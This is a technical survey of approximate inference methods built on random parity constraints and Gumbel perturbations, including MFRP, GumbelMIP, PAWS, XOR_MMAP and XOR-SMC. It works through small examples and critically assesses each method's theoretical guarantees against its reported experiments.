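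In the road scene, suppose the constraint is that P + B must be even, so the car ahead brakes exactly when the pedestrian steps out. The surviving weights are 24, 12, 3 and 6, which add up to 45. If P + B must be odd instead, the survivors add up to 15. Doubling these sums gives 90 and 30, which average 60, the exact total. Mean field now has to treat only P and S as independent, because P determines B. Its bounds on the two sums are 43.4 and 14.5, about 96 percent of the true values, compared with 88 percent for the whole model. Doubling and averaging these bounds gives 57.9, closer to 60 than the 52.7 obtained without a constraint. This constraint is a lucky choice because it removes the strongest interaction in the model, which a constraint on S alone would leave in place.

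For larger models, Gaussian elimination rewrites the m constraints so that each of m variables is the parity of some of the others. The remaining n − m variables are free, and q treats them as independent. The probability that a determined variable k equals 1 is

μ_k = ½ (1 − (1 − 2b_k) ∏ (1 − 2μ_i)),

where the product runs over the free variables in its constraint and b_k is 0 or 1. If k is the parity of two free variables with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and b_k is 0, the formula gives 0.26, the chance that exactly one of them is 1. There are similar formulas for pairs of variables. Together they let a program evaluate the bound exactly for models with unary and pairwise factors, even though q may cover 2^(n−m) configurations.

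*A Hybrid Approach for Probabilistic Inference using Random Projections* (Zhu and Ermon, 2015) introduced the idea of running approximate inference on randomly constrained models. According to Hsu and colleagues, the paper's guarantee held only in expectation.

### The guarantee and its cost

The algorithm is called Mean Field with Random Projections (MFRP). For each m from 0 to n, it draws T sets of constraints, runs mean field on each constrained model, takes the median of the bounds and multiplies it by 2^m. It returns the largest of the n + 1 results. The m = 0 case is ordinary mean field.

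The theorem states that for at least one m, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

Z / (32(n + 1)) ≤ 2^m × median ≤ 4Z,

provided that T is at least ln(n/δ)/0.0042 and that every optimisation reaches its global optimum. For 100 variables, the result lies between Z/3,232 and 4Z. A δ of 0.01 takes 2,193 draws per level, or about 221,000 optimisations over all levels.

On the model of fifty pairs, plain mean field gave 1. With 50 constraints, at least one of the 2^50 allowed configurations survives in about 61 percent of draws, and the median bound is 1. Multiplying that median by 2^50 gives exactly Z.

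The guarantee holds for any family that contains all point masses, the distributions that put all their probability on a single configuration. Mean field is such a family because each variable's probability can be 0 or 1. The best point mass sits on the heaviest surviving configuration, which is the one WISH uses its solver to find, so WISH's theorem applies. The factor n + 1 appears because WISH adds up n + 1 levels, and the largest must be at least 1/(n + 1) of the total.

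The theorem's guarantee is thus weaker than WISH's factor of 16, and it does not show that mean field improves on searching for the heaviest configuration. Allowing distributions that spread their probability can only raise the bound, but the theorem does not show by how much. It also covers only Z. For 100 variables, a marginal computed from two such results could be wrong by a factor of nearly 13,000.

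### What a local optimum leaves

MFRP optimises by coordinate ascent, the usual method for mean field, as described in the review *Variational Inference* (2016). It updates the probability of one free variable at a time to the best value given all the others. This value has an exact formula because the objective is concave in each free variable separately. The objective is not concave in all of them together, so the ascent can stop at a local maximum. Hsu and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, but they say they cannot guarantee that it is a global optimum.

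The upper side of the guarantee holds even when the optimisation is poor. Any q gives a lower bound on Z(A,b), so the expected value of the rescaled result is at most Z. By Markov's inequality, a single result exceeds 4Z with probability at most 1/4, and the median of many draws almost never does. Dividing this median by 4 therefore gives a lower bound on Z with high probability. The lower side is lost, because an ascent that stops early can leave the output too low by any factor. The same is true of WISH when its queries time out, but its solver certifies its answers to the queries that finish.

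Finding the global optimum is hard in general, even without the constraints. Jain and colleagues proved that for Ising models it is NP-hard to approximate the best mean-field value, even with a fairly generous error. They also found that the problem is easy when the strengths of each spin's interactions add up to at most 1, or when every interaction favours agreement and the same outside field acts on every spin. Parity constraints can make both cases hard, since they make even a model without interactions hard to optimise.

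The Future of Life Institute says the paper provides "provable guarantees from traditional variational inference algorithms". The program that Hsu and his co-authors ran provably gives a lower bound on Z, but there is no guarantee of how tight that bound is.

### Experiments on grids

The first tests used square grids of spins with random interactions between −10 and 10. Hsu and colleagues generated five grids of each size and tried up to 20 constraints, with five draws for each number of constraints. They compared the results with plain mean field, junction tree values and an upper bound from tree-reweighted belief propagation. On large grids, MFRP's lower bound exceeded plain mean field's by hundreds of orders of magnitude. MFRP's running time grew in proportion to both the number of spins and the number of constraints.

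The theorem requires about 2,500 draws for a 20 by 20 grid and a δ of 0.01, far more than the five used. Even the guarantee against overestimating Z is weaker with five draws, because their median can exceed 4Z up to 10 percent of the time at each level, and the program picks the largest of 21 levels. Dividing the output by 16 restores 95 percent confidence, which is a small correction when the gap is hundreds of orders of magnitude. The limit of 20 constraints could matter more on other models. For the fifty pairs, it would leave the bound at about a million, nine orders of magnitude too low.

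The size of the gap on the grids is probably due more to local peaks than to the limits of the mean-field family. Twenty constraints multiply the result by only 2^20, or about six orders of magnitude. Entropy cannot add much either, because a typical spin's four interactions add up to about 20 and fix its value almost completely. Most of the gain must then come from higher-weight configurations that plain mean field did not find. Plain mean field also used random restarts, but giving it as many starts as MFRP used in total would have shown how much the constraints themselves contributed.

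### Experiments on models of handwritten digits

The second set of tests used restricted Boltzmann machines with 784 visible units, one per pixel, and 100 or 200 hidden units. They differed in the number of sampling steps per training update. The table gives the lower bounds on log Z, with the gain in Z converted to orders of magnitude. (The paper's text lists 1, 5 and 15 steps for both sizes, but its table has 5, 15 and 25 for the larger one.)

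| Hidden units | Sampling steps | Mean field | MFRP | Gain in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 501 | 501 | none |
| 100 | 5 | 348 | 433 | 10^37 |
| 100 | 15 | 297 | 342 | 10^20 |
| 200 | 5 | 203 | 380 | 10^77 |
| 200 | 15 | 293 | 313 | 10^9 |
| 200 | 25 | 279 | 295 | 10^7 |

MFRP's bound was higher in five of the six cases, but without exact values, its distance from the truth is unknown. As in the WISH experiments, the choice of method affects how the models compare. Among the machines with 200 hidden units, the 5-step model has the lowest estimate of Z under plain mean field and the highest under MFRP.

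The evidence on marginals is much thinner. Hsu and his co-authors combined the marginals from the constrained problems and displayed them as images, with each pixel's brightness showing its probability of being on. They judged that most of these images had clearly improved, and that one, for 100 hidden units and 15 steps, resembled the average of all the digits in the training data. This is encouraging because a mean-field solution stuck on one peak would show something like a single digit. But they gave no error figures. The abstract also claims better marginals on synthetic data, though the reported grid results cover only partition functions.

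### Training with constrained bounds

In *Variational Bayes on Monte Carlo Steroids*, Grover and Ermon (2016) applied the same idea to training generative models in which hidden variables produce the data. The paper acknowledges FLI grant 2016-158687 and the 2016 NSF award, although neither FLI's article nor Ermon's slides lists the paper. The probability of an image under such a model is a sum over all settings of the hidden variables, so each image has its own partition function. The standard method trains the model to raise a variational lower bound on that probability, and can go wrong if the bound is loose.

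Grover and Ermon replaced the standard bound with the median of three randomly constrained bounds, multiplied by 2^k, where k is the number of constraints. Their theorem has the same form as the one for MFRP and also assumes an optimal mean-field solution. The test model had 200 hidden units, and a neural network produced q for each input. The data were silhouette images and papers from the NIPS machine learning conference. Lower scores are better in both rows of the table.

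| Data | Measure | No constraints | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Negative log-likelihood | 251.04 | 245.60 | 248.79 | 256.60 |
| NIPS papers | Log-perplexity | 5009.79 | 4919.35 | 4919.22 | 4920.71 |

Compared with the unconstrained model, five constraints raised the estimated probability of a typical test image by a factor of about 230, while 20 constraints lowered it by a factor of about 260. Grover and Ermon link this difference to the quality of the approximation their algorithm achieves at different values of k. On the papers, all three settings improved the score by about 1.8 percent. The theorem guarantees that a good number of constraints exists but does not identify it, so the user has to find it by trial on each dataset.

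## Exact sampling with integer programming

*Exact Sampling with Integer Linear Programs and Random Perturbations* (Kim, Sabharwal and Ermon, 2016) still uses an integer programming solver but drops the parity constraints. Its algorithm, GumbelMIP, adds random noise to a model's weights and has the solver find the configuration with the highest noisy weight. The result is an exact sample, meaning that each configuration comes up with exactly the probability the model gives it. The paper acknowledges the same FLI grant as Zhao and colleagues' paper.

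### Why an agent needs samples

A sample is a complete configuration, so a planner can use one set of samples to answer many questions. With 1,000 road scenes drawn from the model, a self-driving car can count those with a swerve, count those with both a swerve and a pedestrian, and work out the consequences of braking in each scene. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of samples, not the number of variables. The true probability of a swerve in the road scene is 0.45, and 1,000 exact samples estimate it to within about 3 percentage points 95 percent of the time.

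This works only if the samples come from the right distribution. They usually come from a Markov chain, and the simplest one, the Gibbs sampler, redraws one variable at a time given the current values of all the others. Suppose two binary variables have weight 1 if they agree and one millionth if they differ. A Gibbs sampler that starts at 00 leaves it about once in a million steps, so after 10,000 steps there is a 99% chance that it has visited only 00. Its output would then look steady even though it had missed 11, which is as likely as 00.

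Larger models behave in the same way. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) covers Ising models in which every spin interacts equally with every other. When the interactions are strong, the number of steps needed by a chain that changes one spin at a time grows at least exponentially with the number of spins. A chain that stays among states with most spins up settles quickly. *Low-Temperature Sampling via Equilibrium Disagreements* (Galanis and Štefankovič, 2026) proves a similar result for sparse random networks, where a chain that starts with all n spins up settles within the mostly-up cluster in roughly n^1.5 steps. Such a chain samples one cluster well, but if the clusters are not symmetric, its samples don't show how much probability each one holds.

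Users of Markov chains run statistical tests for signs that a chain has not settled, but these tests cannot prove that it has. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (2010) shows that, under standard assumptions, no fast test can prove this in general. Even when a chain is sure to settle within a known polynomial number of steps, it is computationally hard to tell whether it was close to settling at some earlier time.

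### Sampling as a race

GumbelMIP relies on a result that Kim and colleagues trace to 1954 lectures by Emil Gumbel and Julius Lieblein. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains the result as a race between random arrivals.

Suppose the car in the next lane can keep its lane (weight 6), brake (weight 3) or swerve (weight 1), so Z = 10. Give each action an alarm clock that rings after a random time, with a ringing rate equal to the weight. The chance that a clock of rate w is still silent at time t is e^(−wt). "Keep lane" wins the race if its clock rings at some time t while the other two are silent, which has probability

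∫ 6e^(−6t) × e^(−3t) × e^(−t) dt = 6 ∫ e^(−10t) dt = 6/10,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. The same calculation gives 3/10 for braking and 1/10 for swerving. The winner of the race is therefore an exact sample, and nobody had to compute Z to run it.

A solver works with sums of log-weights, so the ringing times need to be put on a log scale. A clock of rate w rings at time X/w, where X is a random time with rate 1. The negative logarithm of X/w is log w + G, where G = −log X follows the Gumbel distribution, meaning that the chance that G is at most g is exp(−e^(−g)). Because of the negative sign, the first clock to ring has the largest total. Sampling therefore amounts to adding independent Gumbel noise to every log-weight and picking the configuration with the highest total.

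| Action | Weight | Log-weight | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 6 | 1.79 | −0.20 | 1.59 |
| Brake | 3 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With this noise the sample is "brake". Fresh noise gives a new, independent sample.

The highest total can also be used to estimate log Z. The first ring among the three clocks comes at rate 10, the sum of their rates, so the highest total follows a Gumbel distribution with location log Z. Its average is log Z + 0.577, whichever action wins. Averaging the highest totals of 100 races and subtracting 0.577 therefore estimates log Z with a typical error of 0.13, or about 14 percent in Z.

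### One noise value per configuration

A model with n binary variables has 2^n configurations, and each needs its own noise value. No computer could store that many values for a model with 100 variables. An integer program could not express them either, because its objective has to be a short sum over variables, and independent noise can't be written that way.

One shortcut is to attach noise to each value of each variable, which takes only 2n noise values, but the samples are then no longer exact. For example, the rule "if the pedestrian steps out, the car ahead brakes" allows three combinations of P and B: 00, 01 and 11. If they have equal weight, each should come up a third of the time. With noise on the values of P and B, 01 comes up only a quarter of the time, and the other two three eighths each.

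In *On Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, Hazan, Maji and Jaakkola (2013) developed samplers that use few noise values. One is exact, but it sometimes rejects its draw and starts again. The average number of attempts equals an upper bound on the partition function Z, divided by Z, so the sampler is slow when the bound is loose.

GumbelMIP uses the full noise but generates only the part it needs. Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014) developed the idea in *A\* Sampling* to handle continuous distributions, which have infinitely many noise values. They noticed that a program can ignore the noise in a whole region if it knows an upper limit on it. The highest of 2^k independent Gumbel values is itself a Gumbel variable, centred on k log 2, so a program can draw this one number without drawing the others. By symmetry, the configuration with the highest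 value is equally likely to be any of the 2^k.

### GumbelMIP step by step

The algorithm is a branch-and-bound search, in which a solver splits the space into parts and closes every part that provably cannot contain the winner. It begins by drawing the highest noise value for the whole space and a random configuration to hold it. That configuration's log-weight plus its noise is the first score to beat. The solver then repeats these steps until no part remains open:

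1. Take an open part and compute an upper bound on the log-weights in it.
2. Add the part's highest noise value. If the sum does not exceed the best score so far, close the part.
3. Otherwise, split the part in two by fixing one more variable.
4. The half that contains the holder of the highest noise value inherits that value. For the other half, draw a new highest value, which must be below the old one, and a random configuration to hold it.
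5. If the new configuration's score is the best so far, record it.

The three-variable road scene shows how little noise this can take. Suppose the first noise value is 2.7 and is assigned to the scene in which the pedestrian stays put, the car ahead brakes and the other car swerves. This scene has weight 8, so its score is 2.08 + 2.7 = 4.78.

| Part | Highest noise | Largest log-weight | Upper limit on score | Decision |
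|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 2.7 | 3.18 | 5.88 | split on B |
| B = 1 | 2.7 (inherited) | 2.08 | 4.78 | close |
| B = 0 | 1.9 (new) | 3.18 | 5.08 | split on P |
| B = 0, P = 1 | 1.9 (inherited) | 0.69 | 2.59 | close |
| B = 0, P = 0 | 1.2 (new) | 3.18 | 4.38 | close |

The new noise value of 1.9 went to a scene of weight 1, and the value of 1.2 went to the scene of weight 24. Neither scene's total exceeded 4.78, so the sample is the scene of weight 8. The search used three noise values instead of eight.

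The upper bounds come from linear programming (LP). In the integer program for a MAP query, each model variable is a yes-or-no variable, and each interacting pair has four more, one for each combination of values. Linear constraints keep the pair variables consistent with the model variables. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives the LP relaxation, which is easy to solve.

The cruder limit of 24 for scenes with a swerve was too high because the pedestrian factor and the swerve factor could use different values of B. The relaxation makes them agree and immediately gives the correct maximum of 12. It is exact whenever the interactions form a chain or a tree. With loops, its bound can be too high. For example, if three binary variables all interact and each pair scores higher when its values differ, at most two pairs can differ, but the relaxation counts all three as differing by setting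 every variable to one half.

GumbelMIP has to keep searching a part of the space even when its relaxation returns whole numbers. An ordinary solver can stop splitting that part because it has found the best configuration there, but GumbelMIP has only an upper limit on that configuration's noise value at this point.

When no part is open, the closed parts and their bounds prove that no configuration scores higher than the sample for the noise drawn. This is the same kind of certificate as for a MAP query. By the Gumbel result, the sample's distribution is therefore exact, with no constant factor and no failure probability. A checker still has to trust that the noise was random, as with the coin tosses in WISH. The user must also wait for every run to finish, because discarding slow runs would favour configurations that the solver can quickly prove optimal.

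The bounds must always hold for the same reason. *Learning to Bound* (2026) replaces the classical bounds in a branch-and-bound MAP solver with a neural network's predictions, which it calibrates to be valid in 95 to 99.9 percent of cases. In GumbelMIP, one bound that was too low could make the solver discard the part of the search space that contains the winner, so the sample would no longer be provably exact.

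### Stopping the solver early

The search takes exponential time in the worst case, so a user may have to stop it early. It then returns the configuration with the best score so far. Kim and colleagues offer several ways to judge this result.

One approach is to look at the part of the space that the search has covered. For any fixed set of configurations, the highest-scoring configuration is an exact sample from the model restricted to that set. But the search chooses its set as it goes, based on the noise, so this result does not directly apply. For example, if the search stops before the first split, the set contains only the starting configuration, which is uniformly random whatever the weights are.

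Another is the rank of the output among all scores. If the output is really the runner-up, it follows the distribution of a second draw without replacement, after removing the winner. For the car with weights 6, 3 and 1, the runner-up is "swerve" 19 percent of the time, nearly twice the true 10 percent. In a model where no configuration has more than a tiny share of the probability, removing the winner changes almost nothing, and a runner-up is nearly as good as an exact sample. (*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, a 2019 paper on language-like sequence models, uses the same property to draw several different sequences at once.)

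The solver cannot determine the rank, but the open parts put an upper limit on its expected value. If the search in the road scene had stopped after the first split, with the half B = 0 still open, the paper's formula would put the expected rank at 2.15 or less. For a large model with many open parts, the limit can be enormous. These results also do not bound how far the probabilities of early outputs are from the true ones, so a run stopped early gives an approximate sample with no guaranteed accuracy.

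Runs that stop early still give valid bounds on the partition function Z. In every run, the true highest score lies between the best score found and the highest limit on any open part, which are 4.78 and 5.08 in the stopped example. Averaging these two numbers over many runs gives a lower and an upper bound on log Z + 0.577, up to a statistical error that does not depend on the size of the model. If every run finishes, 652 runs are enough to bound Z within a factor of 1.65 on each side, with a failure probability of at most 1 percent per side. That is much tighter than WISH's factor of 16, and for a model of 100 variables it takes fewer solver runs. If some runs stop early, the gap between the two averages shows how much precision was lost.

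### The experiments

Kim and colleagues built GumbelMIP into CPLEX, which let them use its rules for choosing splits and its parallel search on up to 48 threads. They first tested exact sampling on Ising models in which every spin interacts with every other and all interactions favour agreement. GumbelMIP produced exact samples for up to 60 spins. The running time appeared to grow exponentially, but slowly enough that GumbelMIP could handle much larger models than the alternatives. Using more threads shortened the running time considerably.

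All the competing methods stopped at about 35 spins:

- exact methods such as decomposition ran out of memory;
- a version of GumbelMIP that took every factor at its largest value, instead of using LP relaxations, produced no sample within four hours;
- rejection sampling, which draws from a simpler distribution and discards some of the draws, was faster on small models, but its running time then grew very quickly. The reported times leave out the work of building the simpler distribution.

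A model with 35 spins has about 34 billion configurations, which brute force can add up in under a minute at a billion per second. Brute force is impractical at 60 spins, the size of the largest model for which WISH gave a full guarantee.

These models are hard for decomposition methods but suit the LP relaxation, which is exact when every interaction favours agreement. The paper does not report how long exact sampling takes on densely connected models with mixed interactions, where the relaxation can be as loose as in the three-variable example. Tree-shaped models were much easier, as expected, even though GumbelMIP does not treat them specially.

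The paper tests approximate sampling on 8 by 8 grids, which are small enough to compute exact marginals. It compares marginals from 200 samples of GumbelMIP and a Gibbs sampler, each stopped after five and after ten minutes. GumbelMIP's marginals were more accurate, both when all interactions favoured agreement and when they were mixed. The sampler of Hazan and colleagues was faster than GumbelMIP but could be quite inaccurate. The plain Gibbs sampler is a weak baseline, since the paper does not test Markov chains designed to move between clusters.

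The bounds on Z from one of these tests suggest why stopping early worked well. CPLEX found the best configuration very quickly and spent most of its time proving that no other was better. Many of the stopped runs may therefore have already found the exact sample without having proved it.

GumbelMIP can also provide the exact samples needed for blocked Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain method that redraws a whole block of variables at each step, which lets it jump between clusters. The paper tests this on a restricted Boltzmann machine for handwritten digits, with 196 visible and 100 hidden units. Judging by images of the chain's state every 100 steps, larger blocks made it settle much faster. Each step also took longer, and the paper leaves the best block size to future research.

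### Approximate samples by hashing

Three years earlier, *Embed and Project* (2013), by Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, had introduced PAWS, a sampler based on parity constraints. PAWS rounds the weights to a series of levels and adds extra variables, so that a configuration with twice the weight appears twice as often in the enlarged space. It then adds random parity constraints until only a few configurations remain, lists them all and picks one at random. If the searches finish, the probability of each configuration is within a constant factor of the true one, except for a set of very low-weight configurations that PAWS leaves out. The user can bring the factor closer to 1, but this lowers the guaranteed chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, the paper's formulas allow a factor of about 3.4 with settings that guarantee only a 0.8 percent chance of success per attempt, so the program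 may need over a hundred attempts per sample.

On 8 by 8 grids with strong interactions, PAWS gave much more accurate marginals in ten minutes than a Gibbs sampler that took about 100 million steps. The theorem does not cover the settings used in that test, so the accuracy is an experimental finding. PAWS also handled models of up to 330 variables from software testing, where each configuration is a possible run of a program and most configurations have weight zero. It took between 35 seconds and 28 minutes to draw 1,000 samples, while the Gibbs sampler often failed to find any valid run, or found one and never left it.

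## Decisions under uncertainty: marginal MAP with parity constraints

Ermon's team had planned to develop guarantees for decisions in the grant's second year. In December 2016, Xue and colleagues presented XOR_MMAP, an algorithm that provides them. It builds WISH's random parity constraints into one large search for the best action. If the search finishes, the value of the action it finds is very probably within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper acknowledges both the FLI grant and the 2016 NSF award.

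### One action for many scenarios

Let x stand for the variables an agent controls and y for those it does not. A weight w(x, y) measures how much scenario y counts in favour of action x, for example the probability of the scenario multiplied by the benefit of the action in it. The marginal MAP problem is to find

max over x of Σ w(x, y),

where the sum runs over all scenarios y. It combines a MAP query over x with marginal inference over y.

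Suppose a city can stock one emergency depot, either in the centre or on a hill. The probability is 0.4 for calm weather, 0.3 for a flood and 0.3 for snow. The centre depot would reach 10,000 households in calm weather, none in a flood and 2,000 in snow. The hill depot would reach 6,000, 5,000 and 6,000. Each weight in the table is the probability of the weather times the number of households reached, in thousands.

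| Depot | Calm | Flood | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Hill | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The single configuration with the largest weight is the centre depot in calm weather, so an ordinary MAP query would choose the centre. The hill depot is better because it reaches 5,700 households on average, compared with 4,600 for the centre.

The numbers of actions and scenarios both grow exponentially with the number of variables, and evaluating even one action takes a sum over all scenarios. Marginal MAP is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains search problems in which checking each candidate can require a count. It is NP-hard even on tree-shaped models, where MAP queries and marginal probabilities are both easy. Decomposition is fast on a tree because it can remove the variables in a convenient order, but marginal MAP requires all the sums over y before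 any maximisation over x. If one unknown variable interacts with 30 action variables, summing it out first creates a table with 2^30 entries.

Earlier approximate methods replaced the sum with something simpler and then optimised. Sample average approximation draws a fixed set of scenarios, say 1,000, and looks for the action that does best on them. Variational methods such as mean field use a formula that is easy to compute. Neither limits how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one.

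### Searching for the action and the scenarios together

XOR_MMAP first treats the case in which every weight is 0 or 1. The sum for an action x is then N(x), the number of scenarios in which the action succeeds. For a single fixed action, a solver can estimate N(x) by adding l random parity constraints on y and checking whether any successful scenario satisfies them all. The counting lemma, which comes from the WISH paper, gives the reliability of this test for any margin c of at least 2:

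- if N(x) is at least 2^(l+c), some successful scenario survives with probability at least 1 − 2^c/(2^c − 1)²;
- if N(x) is below 2^(l−c), none survives, with at least the same probability.

For c = 3, this probability is 41/49, or about 84 percent. With ten constraints, an action that succeeds in at least 8,192 scenarios passes the test with at least this probability, and one that succeeds in fewer than 128 fails it with at least this probability. The lemma gives no guarantee for actions in between.

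Parity constraints turn the count of scenarios into a question of whether any scenario survives the constraints. Finding an action is also a question of existence, so a solver can search for an action x and a surviving scenario y together. Testing the actions one by one would take too long, because 20 yes-or-no choices already give about a million of them.

A single test per action is not reliable enough for this. Suppose x and y each have n variables, and an action x succeeds only in the one scenario where y equals x. Every action then has a count of 1. But a solver that chooses x and y together can pick any y that satisfies the parity constraints and set x equal to it. The test therefore passes at almost every level up to n, which suggests a count of about 2^n.

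Xue and colleagues prevent this by making every action pass many tests at once:

1. Choose a number of constraints l and make T copies of the unknown variables y.
2. Draw a separate set of l random parity constraints for each copy.
3. Have the solver choose one action x, shared by all the copies, and a scenario for each copy that satisfies its constraints. The goal is to make as many copies as possible successful.
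4. Level l passes if more than half of the copies succeed.
5. Do this for every l from 1 to n. The highest level that passes gives the estimate 2^l, and the solver's x at that level is the chosen action.

Suppose there are 20 action variables, 40 unknown variables and c = 3. A bad action passes any one test with probability at most 0.16, so its chance of passing more than half of 81 tests is at most about 2 in 10^11. There are about a million actions, so the chance that any bad one passes at a given level is at most 1 in 40,000. Over all 40 levels, the chance of an error is at most 1 in 1,000.

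### The number of copies

In general, for m action variables and n unknown ones, the theorem requires

T ≥ (m ln 2 + ln(n/δ)) / α(c),

where δ is the failure probability and α(c) grows with the reliability of a single test. The estimate is then within a factor of about 2^c of the true maximum in either direction, a total range of 2^(2c). The table applies the formula to the same example, with δ = 0.001.

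| Margin c | Total range | Reliability of one test | Copies T | Variables in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.56 | about 3,900 | about 158,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.84 | 81 | 3,260 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.93 | 37 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.97 | 24 | 980 |

The jump at c = 2 comes from the lemma, which gives a probability of only 5/9, so a majority vote needs thousands of copies. The simpler argument that gave 3/4 for WISH also applies here and would reduce the number of copies for a range of 16 from about 3,900 to 171.

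Most of the remaining copies are needed because of the term m ln 2, which accounts for the number of actions. Xue and colleagues describe several ways to use fewer copies. For c = 3, repeating the whole search 36 times per level and taking the majority result reduces the copies in each search from 81 to 52. A binary search over the levels also helps slightly, because fewer levels then have to give the right answer. They also suggest raising the fraction of copies that must succeed above one half, which makes it harder for bad actions to pass.

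The theorem is about the estimated maximum, but its proof also covers the chosen action. If level l passes, that action very probably succeeds in at least 2^(l−c) scenarios. The solver can establish this lower bound even if it runs out of time before finding the best solution, because any solution in which more than half of the copies succeed is enough. Showing that no other action is much better requires proving that higher levels fail, which usually takes longer.

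Once all the levels have finished, the action's count is within a factor of 2^(2c+1) (128 for c = 3) of the best. This guarantee is weak if the best plan succeeds in 99 percent of scenarios, because a plan that succeeds in 1 percent also meets it. It is more useful when the counts of different actions vary by many orders of magnitude, as they can with 2^40 scenarios.

The method handles weights other than 0 and 1 by rounding each up to a power of two and adding binary variables, as in PAWS. With two extra variables in the depot example, the sum for the hill changes from 5.7 to 8 and that for the centre from 4.6 to 6. Rounding at most doubles any weight that is not tiny. Together, the tiny weights add no more than the largest single weight, and the best sum is at least as large as that weight. The guaranteed factor therefore grows at most threefold. Xue and colleagues avoided the medians that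 WISH uses because a median of numbers is difficult to express in an integer program.

### The 2016 experiments

Xue and colleagues compared XOR_MMAP with sample average approximation and with mixed loopy belief propagation, a variational method for marginal MAP. They then used an exact counter to evaluate the action each method chose, so the comparison does not depend on the methods' own estimates.

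The first test used random 2-SAT formulas, in which every condition involves two variables. Each formula had 60 variables, 20 of them for the action, and between 1 and 70 conditions. XOR_MMAP ran with a total range of 1,024 and a failure probability of 0.001, and sample average approximation used 10,000 scenarios. All three methods did equally well on easy formulas. With more than 20 conditions, the actions from belief propagation typically had no successful scenarios, and with more than 60, neither did those from sample average approximation. XOR_MMAP still found actions with more than 2^20 successful scenarios. A typical search took seconds, but a few ran much longer, up to a limit of 30 minutes.

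Sampling failed because it misses rare events. An action that succeeds in 2^20 of the 2^40 scenarios has about a one in a million chance of succeeding in a random one. Nearly every action therefore scores zero on the 10,000 samples, and the optimiser cannot tell good actions from bad ones. However, beating the other methods on these formulas was not very difficult. A fast algorithm can find a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable 2-SAT formula, and the action in that assignment succeeds in at least one scenario.

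The second test used Ising models on 12 by 12 grids with mixed interactions. Between 20 and 80 percent of the spins belonged to the action, and each method had an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory. XOR_MMAP found the best actions in all six settings, and its lead generally grew as the interactions got stronger. On 10 by 10 grids, where an exact solver could finish, its median result was within a factor of about two of the optimum, while the other two methods' results were about ten orders of magnitude below the optimum.

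These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The weighted tests used only three copies, so for 29 action variables (20 percent of the larger grid) and 99 percent confidence, the formula requires a margin c of about 31, which allows an error of nine orders of magnitude in either direction. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the number of copies small for speed and accepted a loose guarantee. The grid results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but they do not show that a tight guarantee is computationally feasible at this size.

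They also tested the method on two applications. In the first, the solver was given the upper half of a handwritten digit and had to fill in the most likely lower half, summing over the hidden units of a neural network. XOR_MMAP and belief propagation both did well, while sample average approximation mostly produced the same faint dot for every digit. In the second, something such as an animal population or a piece of news spreads at random through a network, and the solver had a budget for buying nodes to maximise the chance that it reaches a target. Belief propagation could not run because of the budget constraint. Over 30 synthetic networks, the median chance of reaching the target was higher with the nodes bought by XOR_MMAP than with those bought by sample average approximation.

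### Several counting conditions at once

In marginal MAP, the agent maximizes a single sum. A city planner may instead have to keep several districts connected to shelters with high enough probability while following rules about where shelters can go. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting for Symbolic and Statistical AI Integration With Provable Guarantees* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2023) extended the 2016 method to such problems.

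In a satisfiability modulo counting (SMC) problem, the goal is to find a decision x that satisfies both a logical formula and conditions on counts, such as "f(x, y) is true for at least 2^q scenarios y". Determining whether some action succeeds in at least 2^q scenarios is the special case with one counting condition and no logical formula to satisfy.

Their algorithm, XOR-SMC, replaces each counting condition with a search for one scenario under q random parity constraints. It makes T copies of the whole set of conditions and requires a majority of the copies to hold. This produces a single satisfiability problem that an ordinary solver can handle. If some decision exceeds every required count by a factor of 2^c, XOR-SMC returns "yes" with high probability. If no decision meets the required counts even when they are all divided by 2^c, it returns "no" with high probability. Otherwise, it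 may return either answer.

The margin c has to grow with the number of counting conditions, because a copy holds only if all of its conditions hold, and each can fail by chance. With k conditions, c must be at least log₂(k + 1) + 1, so the factor 2^c is at least 4 for one condition, 8 for three and 16 for seven.

Upper limits on a count are harder to handle. To show that an action rarely leads to an accident, a solver would have to prove that no accident scenario satisfies the parity constraints, but a joint search over x and y can only show that a solution exists. Li and colleagues convert the upper limit into a lower limit on the number of safe scenarios. The conversion is exact, but it makes the approximation much less useful. Suppose accidents may occur in at most 1 percent of scenarios, so at least 99 percent must be safe. The algorithm works with powers of two, so the requirement becomes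 that all scenarios are safe. With a margin of c = 2, a "yes" then guarantees only that a quarter of the scenarios are safe. The algorithm is also guaranteed to answer "yes" only if a decision exceeds the requirement by a factor of four, which is impossible here.

Li and colleagues tested XOR-SMC on placing emergency shelters and on managing a wheat supply chain. They report that it found better solutions than the competing methods on both problems, in less computing time.

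### Trade-offs between uncertain objectives

Real decisions often involve conflicting goals, such as keeping roads open in summer and in winter on one budget. The Pareto frontier is the set of plans that no other plan can beat on one goal without doing worse on another. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) approximates this frontier when each goal's value is a sum over random scenarios.

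The XOR-SMOO algorithm lays a grid over the possible values of the goals, with neighbouring points a factor of two apart. At each point, it checks whether some plan reaches all the values at once, using parity constraints and a majority vote over copies for each goal. It then keeps the plans at the highest points that pass. With two goals and 50 unknown variables for each, this takes about 2,500 searches.

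For goals that are plain counts, the tightest version of the theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that for every plan on the true frontier the algorithm returns a plan at most 32 times worse on each goal. The theorem does not cover frontier plans with very low counts, because a factor of 32 means little close to zero.

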